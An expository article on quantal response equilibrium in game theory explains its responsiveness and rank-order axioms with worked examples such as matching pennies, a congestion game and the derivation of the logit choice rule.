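# Quantal response equilibrium and its responsiveness and rank-order axioms

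## Games with noisy players

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a game theory concept that predicts how people behave when the result of each person's choice depends on what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, the older and better-known prediction, every player always picks a best available action. In a QRE, players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their expected payoff, and each player correctly estimates how often the others err. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Economists have since used it mainly to explain behaviour in laboratory games that departs from Nash equilibrium.

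Most of the content of quantal response equilibrium comes from two axioms. Under responsiveness, a player chooses an action more often when its payoff rises and nothing else changes. Under the rank-order axiom, a player chooses the better of two actions more often than the worse one. Both are close to common sense for a person choosing alone, but their consequences are harder to foresee in a game because one player's mistakes change what is best for the other. These consequences are especially clear in games where the best replies form a cycle.

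### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. In matching pennies, the standard small example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Here the players are Row, who chooses Up or Down, and Column, who chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is Row's payoff.

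| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

At Up and Left, Row wins, so Column would do better by switching to Right. Column wins at Up and Right, so Row would do better by switching to Down. The coins then match again, and Column's best reply is to go back to Left. Row now loses and does better by returning to Up, which brings the players back to the first outcome. At each of the four outcomes, one player wants to switch. A game with this pattern has cyclic best responses, and no combination of definite actions in it is stable.

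Noisy players can still settle into stable probabilities. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and these probabilities add up to one. Let Row play Up with probability q and Column play Left with probability p. The probability q can represent either the bias of a coin that Row tosses in private or the share of people in Row's position who choose Up. Experimenters usually work with shares.

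The expected payoff of an action is the average payoff a player gets from it, given the probabilities of the other players' actions. If Row plays Up, Row wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so Up's expected payoff is 2p − 1. Down's is the opposite, 1 − 2p. For Column, the expected payoff is 1 − 2q from Left and 2q − 1 from Right.

A best response is an action, or a mix of actions, that has the highest expected payoff given the probabilities with which the other players choose their actions. A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a mixed strategy that is a best response to the other players' strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

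Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly. Let p be the probability that Column plays Left. If p were above 1/2, Row would do better with Up than Down and would play Up for certain. Column's best response would then be Right for certain, which would make p 0, a contradiction. If p were below 1/2, Row would play Down for certain, Column would respond with Left for certain, and p would be 1, again a contradiction. So p must be 1/2. The same argument applied to Row's probability gives q = 1/2.

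### Whose payoffs fix the mix

The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions. That average can equal the best available payoff only if every action played with positive probability is itself a best action. Nash turned this into a test for equilibrium, in which a player uses an action only if no other action would give a higher expected payoff. A player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between them.

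Apply this to Column. Write a and b for Column's payoffs from Left when Row plays Up and Down, and c and d for Column's payoffs from Right in the same two cases. Column is indifferent when

qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d,

and solving for q gives

q = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

With the numbers in the table, q is (−2)/(−4), or 1/2. The formula does not include Row's payoffs, even though q is Row's own probability. Row is also indifferent between its actions, so it gains nothing by choosing exactly 1/2. Equilibrium requires that value only because it makes Column indifferent. Raising Row's payoff for Up and Left from 1 to 9 would therefore not change the equilibrium value of q. Many people find that implausible as a description of how anyone would play.

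Best responses also do not depend on the size of a payoff difference. If Column plays Left 51 percent of the time, Up is worth 0.02 and Down is worth −0.02, so the best response is to play Up every time. If Column plays Left 99 percent of the time, the gap is 49 times as large, but the best response is the same. A real player would surely choose Down more often in the first case than in the second.

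### Replacing the best response

A quantal response function turns a player's expected payoffs, one for each action, into a probability for each action. It replaces the best response. The word "quantal" comes from statistics, where quantal choice means choice among separate alternatives.

A simple rule of this kind starts from an even split and shifts probability toward the better action in proportion to the payoff difference. Let one unit of difference shift the probability by 1/8. In matching pennies the difference between Up and Down is 4p − 2, so Row's rule becomes

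q = 1/2 + (4p − 2)/8 = 1/4 + p/2.

Row now plays Up with probability 0.505 when Column plays Left 51 percent of the time, and with probability 0.745 when Column plays Left 99 percent of the time. If Column follows the same rule, p = 3/4 − q/2.

Each player's probabilities now depend on the other's, and a prediction has to satisfy both equations at once. A quantal response equilibrium is a profile of choice probabilities that reproduces itself when each player applies a quantal response function to the expected payoffs the profile creates. Write σ for the profile, π(σ) for the expected payoffs it creates, and P for the players' quantal response functions taken together. A QRE is then a profile σ* with

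σ* = P(π(σ*)).

Such a profile is a fixed point of P, meaning that P maps it to itself. A Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, with best responses in place of P.

For the linear rule, the two equations have the single solution q = p = 1/2, the same even mix as before. The same result holds for any rule, linear or not, under which each player chooses the better action more often and equally good actions equally often. If p were above 1/2, Up would be better and q would be above 1/2; Right would then be better for Column, so p would have to be below 1/2. Starting with p below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that every QRE satisfying their axioms is the even mix in this game. Experimenters therefore cannot use ordinary matching pennies to tell the two theories apart and have to make the payoffs unequal.

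The theories do come apart in a small congestion game from the same economists' later primer, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. Two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 pays V − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there too. Set V at 5/3. Even if the other player is certain to come, location 1 pays 2/3, which beats 0.5, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players always choose it. Now let each player choose location 1 with a probability equal to its share of the total of the two expected payoffs, a rule that works as long as payoffs are positive. The equilibrium condition is

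p = (V − p) / (V − p + 0.5),

and its solution is p = 2/3. At that value location 1 pays 1, twice as much as location 2, and players choose it twice as often.

### Why beliefs are correct

The p on the right side of that equation is a player's belief about the other player, which determines the expected payoffs, while the p on the left is how players actually behave. Setting the two equal is a substantive assumption that QRE shares with Nash equilibrium. The economists Friedman and Mauersberger describe QRE as allowing mistakes in best responding while keeping beliefs consistent with behavior.

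The usual defence of quantal response equilibrium is that players learn. Suppose a player in the congestion game believed the Nash prediction that the other always goes to location 1. Under the ratio rule, that player would choose location 1 with probability of about 0.57. Players who watched one another for a while would see this frequency instead of 1 and revise their beliefs. A belief of 0.57 produces a choice probability of 0.69, a belief of 0.69 produces 0.66, and the sequence converges to 2/3. At that point the observed frequencies match the players' beliefs, so nobody has a reason to revise them. As Goeree and colleagues put it in the primer, there is "no opportunity for learning".

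This defence works better for experienced players than for beginners. Someone playing a game for the first time has had no chance to learn how often others err, and the adjustment may not go so smoothly in every game. Many experiments therefore run for several rounds and randomly match players with new partners each round. A player in a QRE has correct beliefs about the probabilities of the other player's actions, but still does not know which action the other will choose this time.

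Because players allow for one another's mistakes, noise can move average choices far from the Nash prediction. The 2018 primer describes a pricing experiment by Capra and co-authors in which two firms chose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sold one unit, while the more expensive firm had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting a rival was always profitable, so the Nash price was 60 whatever the fraction. Prices averaged about 69 when the fraction was 0.2, and 121 when it was 0.8 and firms lost little by being undercut. A QRE with a noise level taken from an earlier, different experiment gives averages of 78 and 128. Both are somewhat too high, but the QRE reproduces the large gap between the two treatments, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no gap. The QRE prices are higher because of feedback. If others sometimes price high by mistake, a firm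 loses less by pricing high, so every firm does it more.

### Why an equilibrium exists

A short proof shows that a self-reproducing profile always exists if the quantal response functions are continuous, meaning that small changes in expected payoffs never make the choice probabilities jump.

With one unknown, a graph of the choice probability against the belief p is enough to show that an equilibrium exists. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the curve begins on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal, and wherever it does, belief and choice probability are equal. In the congestion game, the curve falls from about 0.77 to about 0.57 and meets the diagonal at 2/3.

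For larger games, the existence of a QRE follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to the theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) The set of all mixed-strategy profiles has these properties; in a game with two players and two actions each, it is the square of all pairs (q, p). Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities in a profile, and the quantal response functions are continuous by assumption. Computing the payoffs from a profile and then applying the response functions to them therefore defines a continuous function from the set into itself. This function has a fixed point, which is a QRE.

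Proving that a Nash equilibrium exists is harder, because best responses can jump. In matching pennies, Row's best response switches from always playing Down to always playing Up as p passes 1/2. Nash's 1951 proof avoids this problem by constructing a continuous function. The function adds weight to every action that would earn more than the player's current mix, in proportion to the gain, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It leaves only equilibria unchanged. Proving that a QRE exists requires no such construction, because players' responses are continuous by definition.

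Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but there may be more than one. Goeree and colleagues find three QRE at a single noise level in a two-player game from the 2018 primer, where each player's return depends on the lower of the two efforts. The probability of high effort is close to 0 in one, about 0.37 in another and close to 1 in the third.

### Where the idea came from

Noisy choice entered the social sciences through psychology. Experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which sound was louder, and found that errors were more common when the difference was small. Thurstone modelled such judgements in 1927. In 1959 Luce used simple axioms to derive a rule in which choice probabilities are proportional to the strengths of the stimuli. The congestion game above uses this rule, with expected payoffs as the stimuli. Game theorists were late to study payoff-related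 mistakes. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that private disturbances to payoffs can make players who never randomise appear to others to do so, but he was interested in what happens as the disturbances vanish. Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, allowed departures from best responses that do not vanish. He required only that an action's probability never fall as its expected payoff rises, and worked with a linear rule much like the one applied to matching pennies above.

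McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the general theory in 1995. They used the statistical models that econometricians already applied to individual choice, proved that an equilibrium exists, and fitted the logit version, in which probabilities depend exponentially on payoffs, to data from several experiments. Their follow-up, *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996), identifies the key feature of the equilibrium as players choosing better strategies with higher probability than worse ones. The general theory did not guarantee this. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok pointed out in 2004 that a researcher free to choose any distribution of noise could make a QRE match any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues responded in 2005 by placing four axioms directly on the quantal response function instead of starting from the noise: continuity, positive probability for every action, responsiveness, and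 the rank-order axiom, which they call monotonicity.

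## What responsiveness and rank-order require

The four axioms restrict how a player's choice probabilities depend on that player's own expected payoffs. Here π is the vector of the player's expected payoffs, πⱼ is the expected payoff of action j, and Pⱼ(π) is the probability that the player chooses action j. Goeree and colleagues call a quantal response function regular if it satisfies all four axioms. In a regular QRE, every player's response function is regular.

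| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Interiority | Pⱼ(π) > 0 for every j and every π | The player chooses every action with positive probability. |
| Continuity | Pⱼ(π) is continuous and differentiable in π | Small changes in payoffs never make the probabilities jump. |
| Responsiveness | ∂Pⱼ(π)/∂πⱼ > 0 for every j and every π | Raising one action's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability. |
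| Rank-order | πⱼ > πₖ implies Pⱼ(π) > Pₖ(π) | The player chooses the better of two actions more often. |

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call interiority and continuity "non-falsifiable technical axioms". No finite set of observations can contradict them. For example, if nobody in a session chooses Down, its probability may still have been one in ten thousand. Interiority also prevents a model from giving an action zero probability, in which case a single player choosing that action would refute the model. The other two axioms, responsiveness and rank-order, have what Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, call "significant economic content".

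The axioms apply to every payoff vector, including those that the game at hand could never produce. The linear rule for matching pennies was q = 1/2 + d/8, where d is the lead of Up over Down. It reaches 1 at a lead of 4 and has to stay there for larger leads, so it violates both interiority and responsiveness. These violations did not show up in matching pennies because leads in that game never exceed 2.

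Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, define responsiveness without derivatives, as the requirement that adding any η > 0 to πⱼ alone strictly raises Pⱼ. This is slightly weaker than requiring a positive derivative, because a strictly increasing function can have zero slope at a single point. The arguments below need only this weaker version.

### One payoff vector or two

Most economists follow Goeree and colleagues and call the rank-order axiom "monotonicity". This name is easily confused with responsiveness, since a probability that rises with its own payoff is also monotone. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum also needed to distinguish the axiom from cyclic monotonicity, a set of inequalities that link payoffs and choices across several games, which they use for their test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2018). They therefore took the name "rank-order" from a 2007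 paper by Fox on consumer choice.

Rank-order compares how often a player chooses different actions at a given payoff vector, while responsiveness concerns how often the player chooses one action as its expected payoff changes. Suppose three actions have expected payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Rank-order implies that the player chooses action 1 most often and action 3 least often. If the payoff of action 2 rises to 2.5, the ranking doesn't change, so rank-order still predicts only that ordering. Responsiveness implies that the player chooses action 2 more often than before.

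Haile and colleagues point out that a researcher can check rank-order directly in any single game, by computing expected payoffs from the observed frequencies and comparing the order of actions by payoff with their order by frequency. Checking responsiveness takes at least two games, and the comparison is awkward because raising one of Row's payoffs in the table may change how Column plays, which changes the expected payoffs of all Row's actions. The action whose entry was raised could even end up with a lower expected payoff than before.

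Rank-order is also purely ordinal. With three unequal payoffs, it determines which of six possible orderings the probabilities follow, but not their sizes. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (Velez and Brown, 2019) gives an example in which a player's three actions differ in expected payoff by steps of only 0.01 and 0.02. Frequencies of 3, 35 and 62 percent satisfy the axiom, and so would 33, 33.3 and 33.7 percent.

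### Equal payoffs, equal probabilities

Rank-order as stated covers only unequal payoffs. Together with continuity, however, it also settles ties: if πⱼ = πₖ, then Pⱼ(π) = Pₖ(π).

Suppose actions j and k have the same payoff, but the player chooses j with probability 0.4 and k with probability 0.3. If the payoff of k rises by any amount, however small, rank-order requires the player to choose k more often than j. But by continuity, a small enough rise changes the probabilities too little to close the gap of 0.1. The same contradiction arises for a gap of any size, so the player must choose actions with equal payoffs equally often.

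A player with a regular response function chooses equally good actions with equal probability, but may still treat labels differently when payoffs are unequal. Row could choose Up with probability 0.9 when Up's payoff is higher by 2, and Down with probability only 0.7 when Down's payoff is higher by 2, without breaking any of the four axioms. A further condition, label independence, rules this out by requiring that permuting the payoffs permutes the probabilities in the same way. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Under label independence, payoffs of 2, 3 and 1 must then give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

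### Neither axiom implies the other

A player with a habit can be responsive and still break rank-order. Let the player weight each action by the exponential of its payoff and choose in proportion to the weights, which is a logit rule, but first add a fixed bonus of 1 to action 1:

P₁ = exp(π₁ + 1) / [exp(π₁ + 1) + exp(π₂)].

The rule is responsive because raising either action's payoff always raises the probability of choosing that action. It is also continuous and interior. But the player chooses action 1 with probability 0.73 when the payoffs are equal, and with probability 0.62 when action 2 is better by 0.5. The rule violates rank-order whenever action 2 is better by less than the bonus.

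The opposite failure takes a rule that peaks. Let d be the lead of action 1 over action 2, and let

P₁ = 1/2 + 0.8d / (1 + d²).

This probability is above 1/2 when d is positive and below 1/2 when d is negative, so the player always chooses the better action more often than the worse one. It stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and has no jumps. But once the better action's lead exceeds 1, improving that action further makes the player choose it less often. The probability of choosing it falls from 0.90 at a lead of 1 to 0.82 at a lead of 2 and 0.58 at a lead of 10.

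In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) study a milder case, in which responses depend only on how the payoffs rank. A player might choose the best of three actions with probability 0.5, the next with 0.3 and the worst with 0.2, however far apart their payoffs are. The probabilities then follow the ranking exactly, but raising a payoff has no effect until it overtakes another one. Goeree and Louis call such responses "flat".

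### With two actions, one axiom nearly gives the other

The habit rule violates rank-order because it favours one action by its label when payoffs are tied. If a rule has no such bias and there are only two actions, responsiveness implies rank-order.

Suppose π₁ > π₂. Start from a tie in which both actions have payoff π₂. A player who is indifferent to labels then chooses each with probability 1/2. Now raise the payoff of action 1 to π₁ and hold the other fixed. By responsiveness, P₁ rises above 1/2. The two probabilities sum to one, so P₂ falls below 1/2, and the player chooses the better action more often. The proof requires indifference to labels only at the tie, not full label independence.

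With three actions, the last step fails. When action 1's payoff rises, P₁ goes up, and the other two probabilities together must fall by the same amount. But responsiveness allows one of them to rise too, if the third falls enough to offset both increases. Suppose actions 1 and 2 both pay 0.5, action 3 pays 2.8, and the player chooses them with probabilities 0.13, 0.13 and 0.74. Now suppose action 1's payoff rises to 0.9 and the probabilities become 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69. P₁ has risen, as responsiveness requires, but the player now chooses action 2 more often than action 1, even though action 2 has the lowest payoff of the three.

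A rule that treats all labels alike can produce these numbers. Let uⱼ be the payoff of action j minus the average payoff of the three, let S be the sum of the three squared u's, and set

Pⱼ = 1/3 + 0.05(3uⱼ + 3uⱼ² − S).

The probabilities add up to one, and the derivative of Pⱼ with respect to πⱼ is 0.1(1 + uⱼ). The rule is therefore responsive as long as no action's payoff is 1 or more below the average, which is true of both payoff vectors in the example.

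The two-action proof extends to more than two actions if we add substitutability, which means that raising one action's payoff lowers the probabilities of the others. If actions 1 and 2 start tied, increasing π₁ raises P₁ and lowers P₂, so P₁ ends up larger than P₂, whatever happens to the remaining actions. Goeree and colleagues use this argument to show that certain kinds of payoff shock lead to rank-order. Substitutability is not necessary, however, since they also construct a regular response function that lacks it.

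### Trembles, best responses and coin tosses

In a simpler model of error, the constant tremble, the player picks an action at random with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses the best one. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 and a tremble probability of 0.15, the player chooses the best action with probability 0.90 and each of the others with probability 0.05. In 1992, before they developed QRE, McKelvey and Palfrey used errors unrelated to payoffs to analyse a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass.

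Constant trembles keep every probability positive but violate responsiveness. The probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 if the best action's payoff rises from 3 to 300, and they jump when another action becomes the best. Rank-order holds with only two actions but fails with three, because the second-best action is no more likely than the worst. QRE was meant to replace the assumption that a player is as likely to make a ruinous mistake as a trivial one.

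Exact best response violates both responsiveness and rank-order. The player never chooses an inferior action, so raising its payoff doesn't change its probability until that payoff reaches the highest one. With three unequal payoffs, the two worse actions both have probability zero, which violates rank-order. Uniform choice, in which the player picks every action equally often regardless of payoffs, is interior and continuous but neither responsive nor rank-ordered.

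| Rule | Interiority | Continuity | Responsiveness | Rank-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with a bonus for one label | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1/2 + 0.8d/(1 + d²) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Constant trembles | yes | no | no | with two actions only |
| Exact best response | no | no | no | with two actions only |
| Uniform choice | yes | yes | no | no |

Trembles, best response and uniform choice all satisfy weaker forms of the two main axioms, in which a better action is never less likely than a worse one and raising an action's payoff never lowers its probability. Best response is a limit of regular rules as noise goes to zero, and uniform choice is a limit as noise grows without bound. Strict inequalities often become weak in a limit.

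*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a weak comparison of expected payoffs, combined with one other condition, singles out Nash equilibrium and logit QRE. The other condition is that when people play two unrelated games at once, the predictions must include treating each game separately.

### Rationality or regularity

Goeree and colleagues describe the rank-order axiom as a "weak form of rational choice" and see a hint of anti-rationality in any rule that breaks it. An example supports their view. Under the habit rule, a player who faces payoffs of 0 and 0.5 chooses the worse action with probability 0.62. Swapping the two probabilities would raise the player's expected payoff from 0.19 to 0.31 without making the choices any less noisy.

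Responsiveness can be defended in a similar way by comparing situations. The player with the peaked rule chooses the better action with probability 0.90 when it leads by 1 and 0.82 when it leads by 2. Swapping those probabilities would raise the player's expected payoff by 0.16 in the second situation and lower it by 0.08 in the first. A similar swap would produce a net gain for any violation of either axiom that reverses the required order.

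But the argument supports only the weak forms of the axioms. A perfectly rational player would choose neither the second-best action nor the worst, and so has no reason to choose the second-best more often. The strict axioms, and interiority even more clearly, describe how people distribute their mistakes. They are therefore empirical regularities, which people could violate for reasons that have little to do with irrationality.

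One such reason is that some options are similar. Suppose a commuter can drive, which is worth 2.0, or take either of two nearly identical buses, each worth 2.1. If the commuter first chooses between car and bus about evenly, then takes whichever bus comes, they drive about half the time and ride each bus about a quarter of the time, so the worst option is the most common choice. Economists who study consumer demand often use a model called nested logit, which groups similar options in this way. Haile and colleagues note that it violates rank-order. The objection is weaker for a laboratory game with abstract labels, where the actions seldom form natural groups.

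Attitudes to risk can make players appear to break rank-order when the experimenter computes expected payoffs in money. Suppose one action pays 5 for certain and another pays 0 or 11 with equal chances, for an average of 5.5. Cautious players will often prefer the 5, despite its lower average. Sandomirskiy and colleagues propose a weaker axiom that avoids this problem. It ranks one action above another only if, for every threshold, the first is at least as likely to pay more than that threshold, and strictly more likely for some. The certain 5 is more likely to pay above 4 but less likely to pay above 6, so the axiom leaves the two actions unranked. Every regular QRE satisfies this axiom.

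Players can also misjudge what their opponents will do. The axioms use expected payoffs based on the opponents' true probabilities, so a player with mistaken beliefs may rank the actions differently. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward asked subjects several times what they expected their opponents to do in the same game, with no feedback in between. Most subjects' answers varied. In the model they fitted to the data, this noise in beliefs mattered as much as noise in choices given beliefs. A failure of rank-order in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that people choose badly given their own beliefs.

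Responsiveness is most likely to fail when noise grows with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues remark that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. The peaked rule illustrates how such noise could violate responsiveness. It is equivalent to choosing by payoff plus noise, where the noise in the comparison is spread evenly between −w and w, and w is 1.25 at a lead of 1 but 3.125 at a lead of 2. When the lead doubles, the noise grows two and a half times, so the better action is chosen less often. If the noise grew in proportion to the lead, the probability would not change. Responsiveness can therefore hold despite some growth in noise, provided that the noise grows more slowly than the lead.

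Evidence from auctions suggests that the axioms are better understood as regularities in behavior than as requirements of rationality. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value never does worse than any other bid. Yet in the experiments that Velez and Brown cite from 1993 and 2017, bidders consistently bid their true value less than 30 percent of the time. Velez and Brown's explanation is that many other bids earn almost as much when opponents behave sensibly. They still expect people to choose higher-paying options more often. Goeree and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no systematic evidence of people doing the reverse.

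## How logit noise produces both axioms

Most applied work on quantal response equilibrium uses the logit rule. A player who follows it chooses action j with probability

Pⱼ = exp(λπⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions. The number λ is the precision, which sets how sharply choice follows payoffs. For any positive, finite λ the rule satisfies all four axioms. The same formula also follows from two quite different accounts of what a player is doing, and from a set of axioms that never mention response functions.

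In a logit QRE every player follows this rule. In the congestion game, where location 1 pays 5/3 − p and location 2 pays 0.5, the equilibrium condition becomes

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(7/6 − p))].

The solution is about 0.63 when λ is 1 and 0.84 when λ is 5. In the Nash equilibrium it is 1.

### From payoff shocks to the formula

A payoff shock is a random amount, seen only by the player, that is added to an action's expected payoff. It can represent a misjudgement, a passing mood or a taste that the experimenter cannot observe. If action j has expected payoff πⱼ and shock εⱼ, its total is Tⱼ = πⱼ + εⱼ. The player always takes the action with the highest total, but an observer who knows only the expected payoffs can at best give each action a probability.

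Logit follows if the shocks are independent across actions and each has a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme-value distribution:

Pr(εⱼ ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−λx)).

This distribution has a single peak and a longer right tail. Its mean is about 0.58/λ and its standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, so higher precision means smaller shocks. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, shift the distribution to have mean zero, which changes no choice because it adds the same amount to every total.

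The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many independent draws, so it would suit a player who judges each action by the best of many possible outcomes. The more important reason for using it is probably practical. Betancourt (2026) points out in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that most distributions of extreme values give choice probabilities with no closed formula, and that the Gumbel is the exception.

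To derive the formula, write wⱼ for exp(λπⱼ). The total of action k is at most t if its shock is at most t − πₖ, which has probability

Pr(Tₖ ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−λ(t − πₖ))) = exp(−wₖe^(−λt)).

Since the shocks are independent, the probability that every action other than j has a total of at most t is the product of these terms. The exponents add, so the product is exp(−We^(−λt)), where W is the sum of the other actions' weights.

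Action j wins with total t if Tⱼ equals t and all the other totals are lower. The density of Tⱼ at t is the derivative of its distribution function, λwⱼe^(−λt) exp(−wⱼe^(−λt)). Multiplying this density by the probability for the other actions and integrating over all t gives

Pⱼ = ∫ λwⱼe^(−λt) exp(−(wⱼ + W)e^(−λt)) dt.

Now substitute s = e^(−λt). As t runs from minus infinity to infinity, s runs from infinity down to 0, and λe^(−λt)dt becomes −ds. The integral simplifies to

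Pⱼ = ∫₀^∞ wⱼ exp(−(wⱼ + W)s) ds = wⱼ / (wⱼ + W),

which is the logit formula.

The largest of the other totals has the same kind of distribution as a single total, with W in place of one weight. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, uses this to reduce a choice among many actions to a choice between two. With λ = 1 and payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, the best action is chosen exactly as often as it would be against a single action with a payoff of ln(e + e²), or about 2.31.

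According to *Logit* (Train, 2003), Luce first derived the logit formula in 1959 from an assumption about the choice probabilities themselves. Marley then showed that extreme-value shocks lead to the formula. In 1974 McFadden proved the converse, that if independent shocks with a common distribution produce the logit formula, that distribution must be extreme-value.

### Proving the axioms

Interiority and continuity are immediate, because the exponential function is smooth and always positive. For responsiveness, raise πⱼ and hold the other payoffs fixed. W then stays the same, and wⱼ grows at the rate λwⱼ. By the quotient rule,

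∂Pⱼ/∂πⱼ = λwⱼW / (wⱼ + W)² = λPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ).

Pⱼ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative is positive whenever λ is. It reaches its maximum of λ/4 when Pⱼ is 1/2. A small bonus therefore changes behaviour most when the player chooses the action half the time, and hardly at all when the player almost always or almost never chooses it.

For rank-order, divide one probability by another. The denominators cancel, leaving

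Pⱼ/Pₖ = exp(λ(πⱼ − πₖ)).

With λ positive, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when πⱼ exceeds πₖ.

With λ = 1 and payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, in the same order as the payoffs. If the first payoff rises to 2, the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The player chooses action 1 more than twice as often as before, and exactly as often as action 2, because their payoffs are now equal.

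The proofs break down at the two ends of the range of λ, as the probabilities for payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 illustrate.

| Precision λ | Action paying 1 | Action paying 2 | Action paying 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| limit as λ grows | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 0, the logit rule gives every action the same probability. The derivative of an action's probability with respect to its payoff is zero, and the ratio of any two probabilities is 1, so the strict responsiveness and rank-order axioms both fail. As λ grows without bound, the probability of every inferior action goes to zero, so the rule approaches exact best response and interiority fails in the limit.

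At any finite λ, by contrast, every action in a logit QRE has a probability of at least exp(−λD)/n, where D is the largest gap between any player's highest and lowest payoffs and n is the largest number of actions available to any player. Tatarenko and Etesami (2025) give this bound in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex*. They also show that no player could gain more than ln(n)/λ by switching to a best response. In the congestion game with λ = 5, this limit is 0.14, and the actual gain from always choosing location 1 would be about 0.05.

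The equilibria therefore approach Nash equilibria as λ rises and the error vanishes. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit QRE approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost every game this process selects a single one.

### What logit adds to the axioms

Logit is much more specific than the four axioms require. The ratio Pⱼ/Pₖ depends only on the payoffs of actions j and k, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. When action 1 improved in the example above, actions 2 and 3 both lost 13 percent of their probability, and action 3 remained 2.72 times as likely as action 2. Luce started from this independence assumption, and the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) derives logit from it together with the axiom that every probability is positive.

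The property is useful because it gives the probabilities for any smaller set of actions. Without action 3, the player in the example chooses actions 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.27 and 0.73. But the property also rules out a commuter who treats two similar buses as one option. Suppose that commuter drives half the time and takes the only bus half the time. If the company adds an identical bus, logit gives all three options a probability of 1/3, so the commuter drives less often. The error comes from assuming independent shocks, since a commuter who is in the mood for one bus should be in the mood for the other. Betancourt adds that we can't tell which pattern is right from choices over a single set of options, because the property concerns what happens when the set changes.

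Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the logit choice probabilities, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. A participation fee paid whatever the player does therefore leaves the prediction unchanged. Adding a constant does change the probabilities under the ratio rule used earlier for the congestion game. That rule gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for payoffs of 1 and 0.5, but 0.51 and 0.49 if both payoffs rise by 10.

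Cross-effects are symmetric because raising πₖ changes Pⱼ at the rate −λPⱼPₖ, which stays the same when j and k are exchanged. In the example, a small rise in action 3's payoff lowers action 1's probability at a rate of 0.06 per unit, and a small rise in action 1's payoff lowers action 3's probability at the same rate. Goeree and colleagues show that this symmetry and the irrelevance of added constants both come from adding shocks to payoffs, whatever the shocks' distribution. They see no economic principle behind either property. A player's choices could easily satisfy responsiveness and rank-order without having these two properties.

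The value of λ also depends on the units of payoff. Only the product of λ and the payoff enters the formula, so a λ of 1 for payoffs in dollars is the same as a λ of 0.01 for payoffs in cents. If the payoffs themselves double, from 1, 2 and 3 dollars to 2, 4 and 6, and λ stays at 1 per dollar, the probabilities move from 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Bierlaire notes that researchers who must also estimate the payoffs, as in studies of consumer choice, cannot use the data to separate them from the scale parameter. In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the money payoffs and can estimate λ, but an estimate from one experiment means little in another unless both use the same units.

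### Payoff plus entropy

The shock model describes a player who never randomises. The logit formula also describes a player who randomises on purpose. Let this player choose probabilities pⱼ to maximise

Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ + (1/λ)H(p), where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when the player chooses one action for certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the player chooses all n actions equally often. The second term can be read as a penalty for the effort of concentrating on the best action, and this penalty is smaller when λ is higher. Stahl derived logit from such a penalty in 1990.

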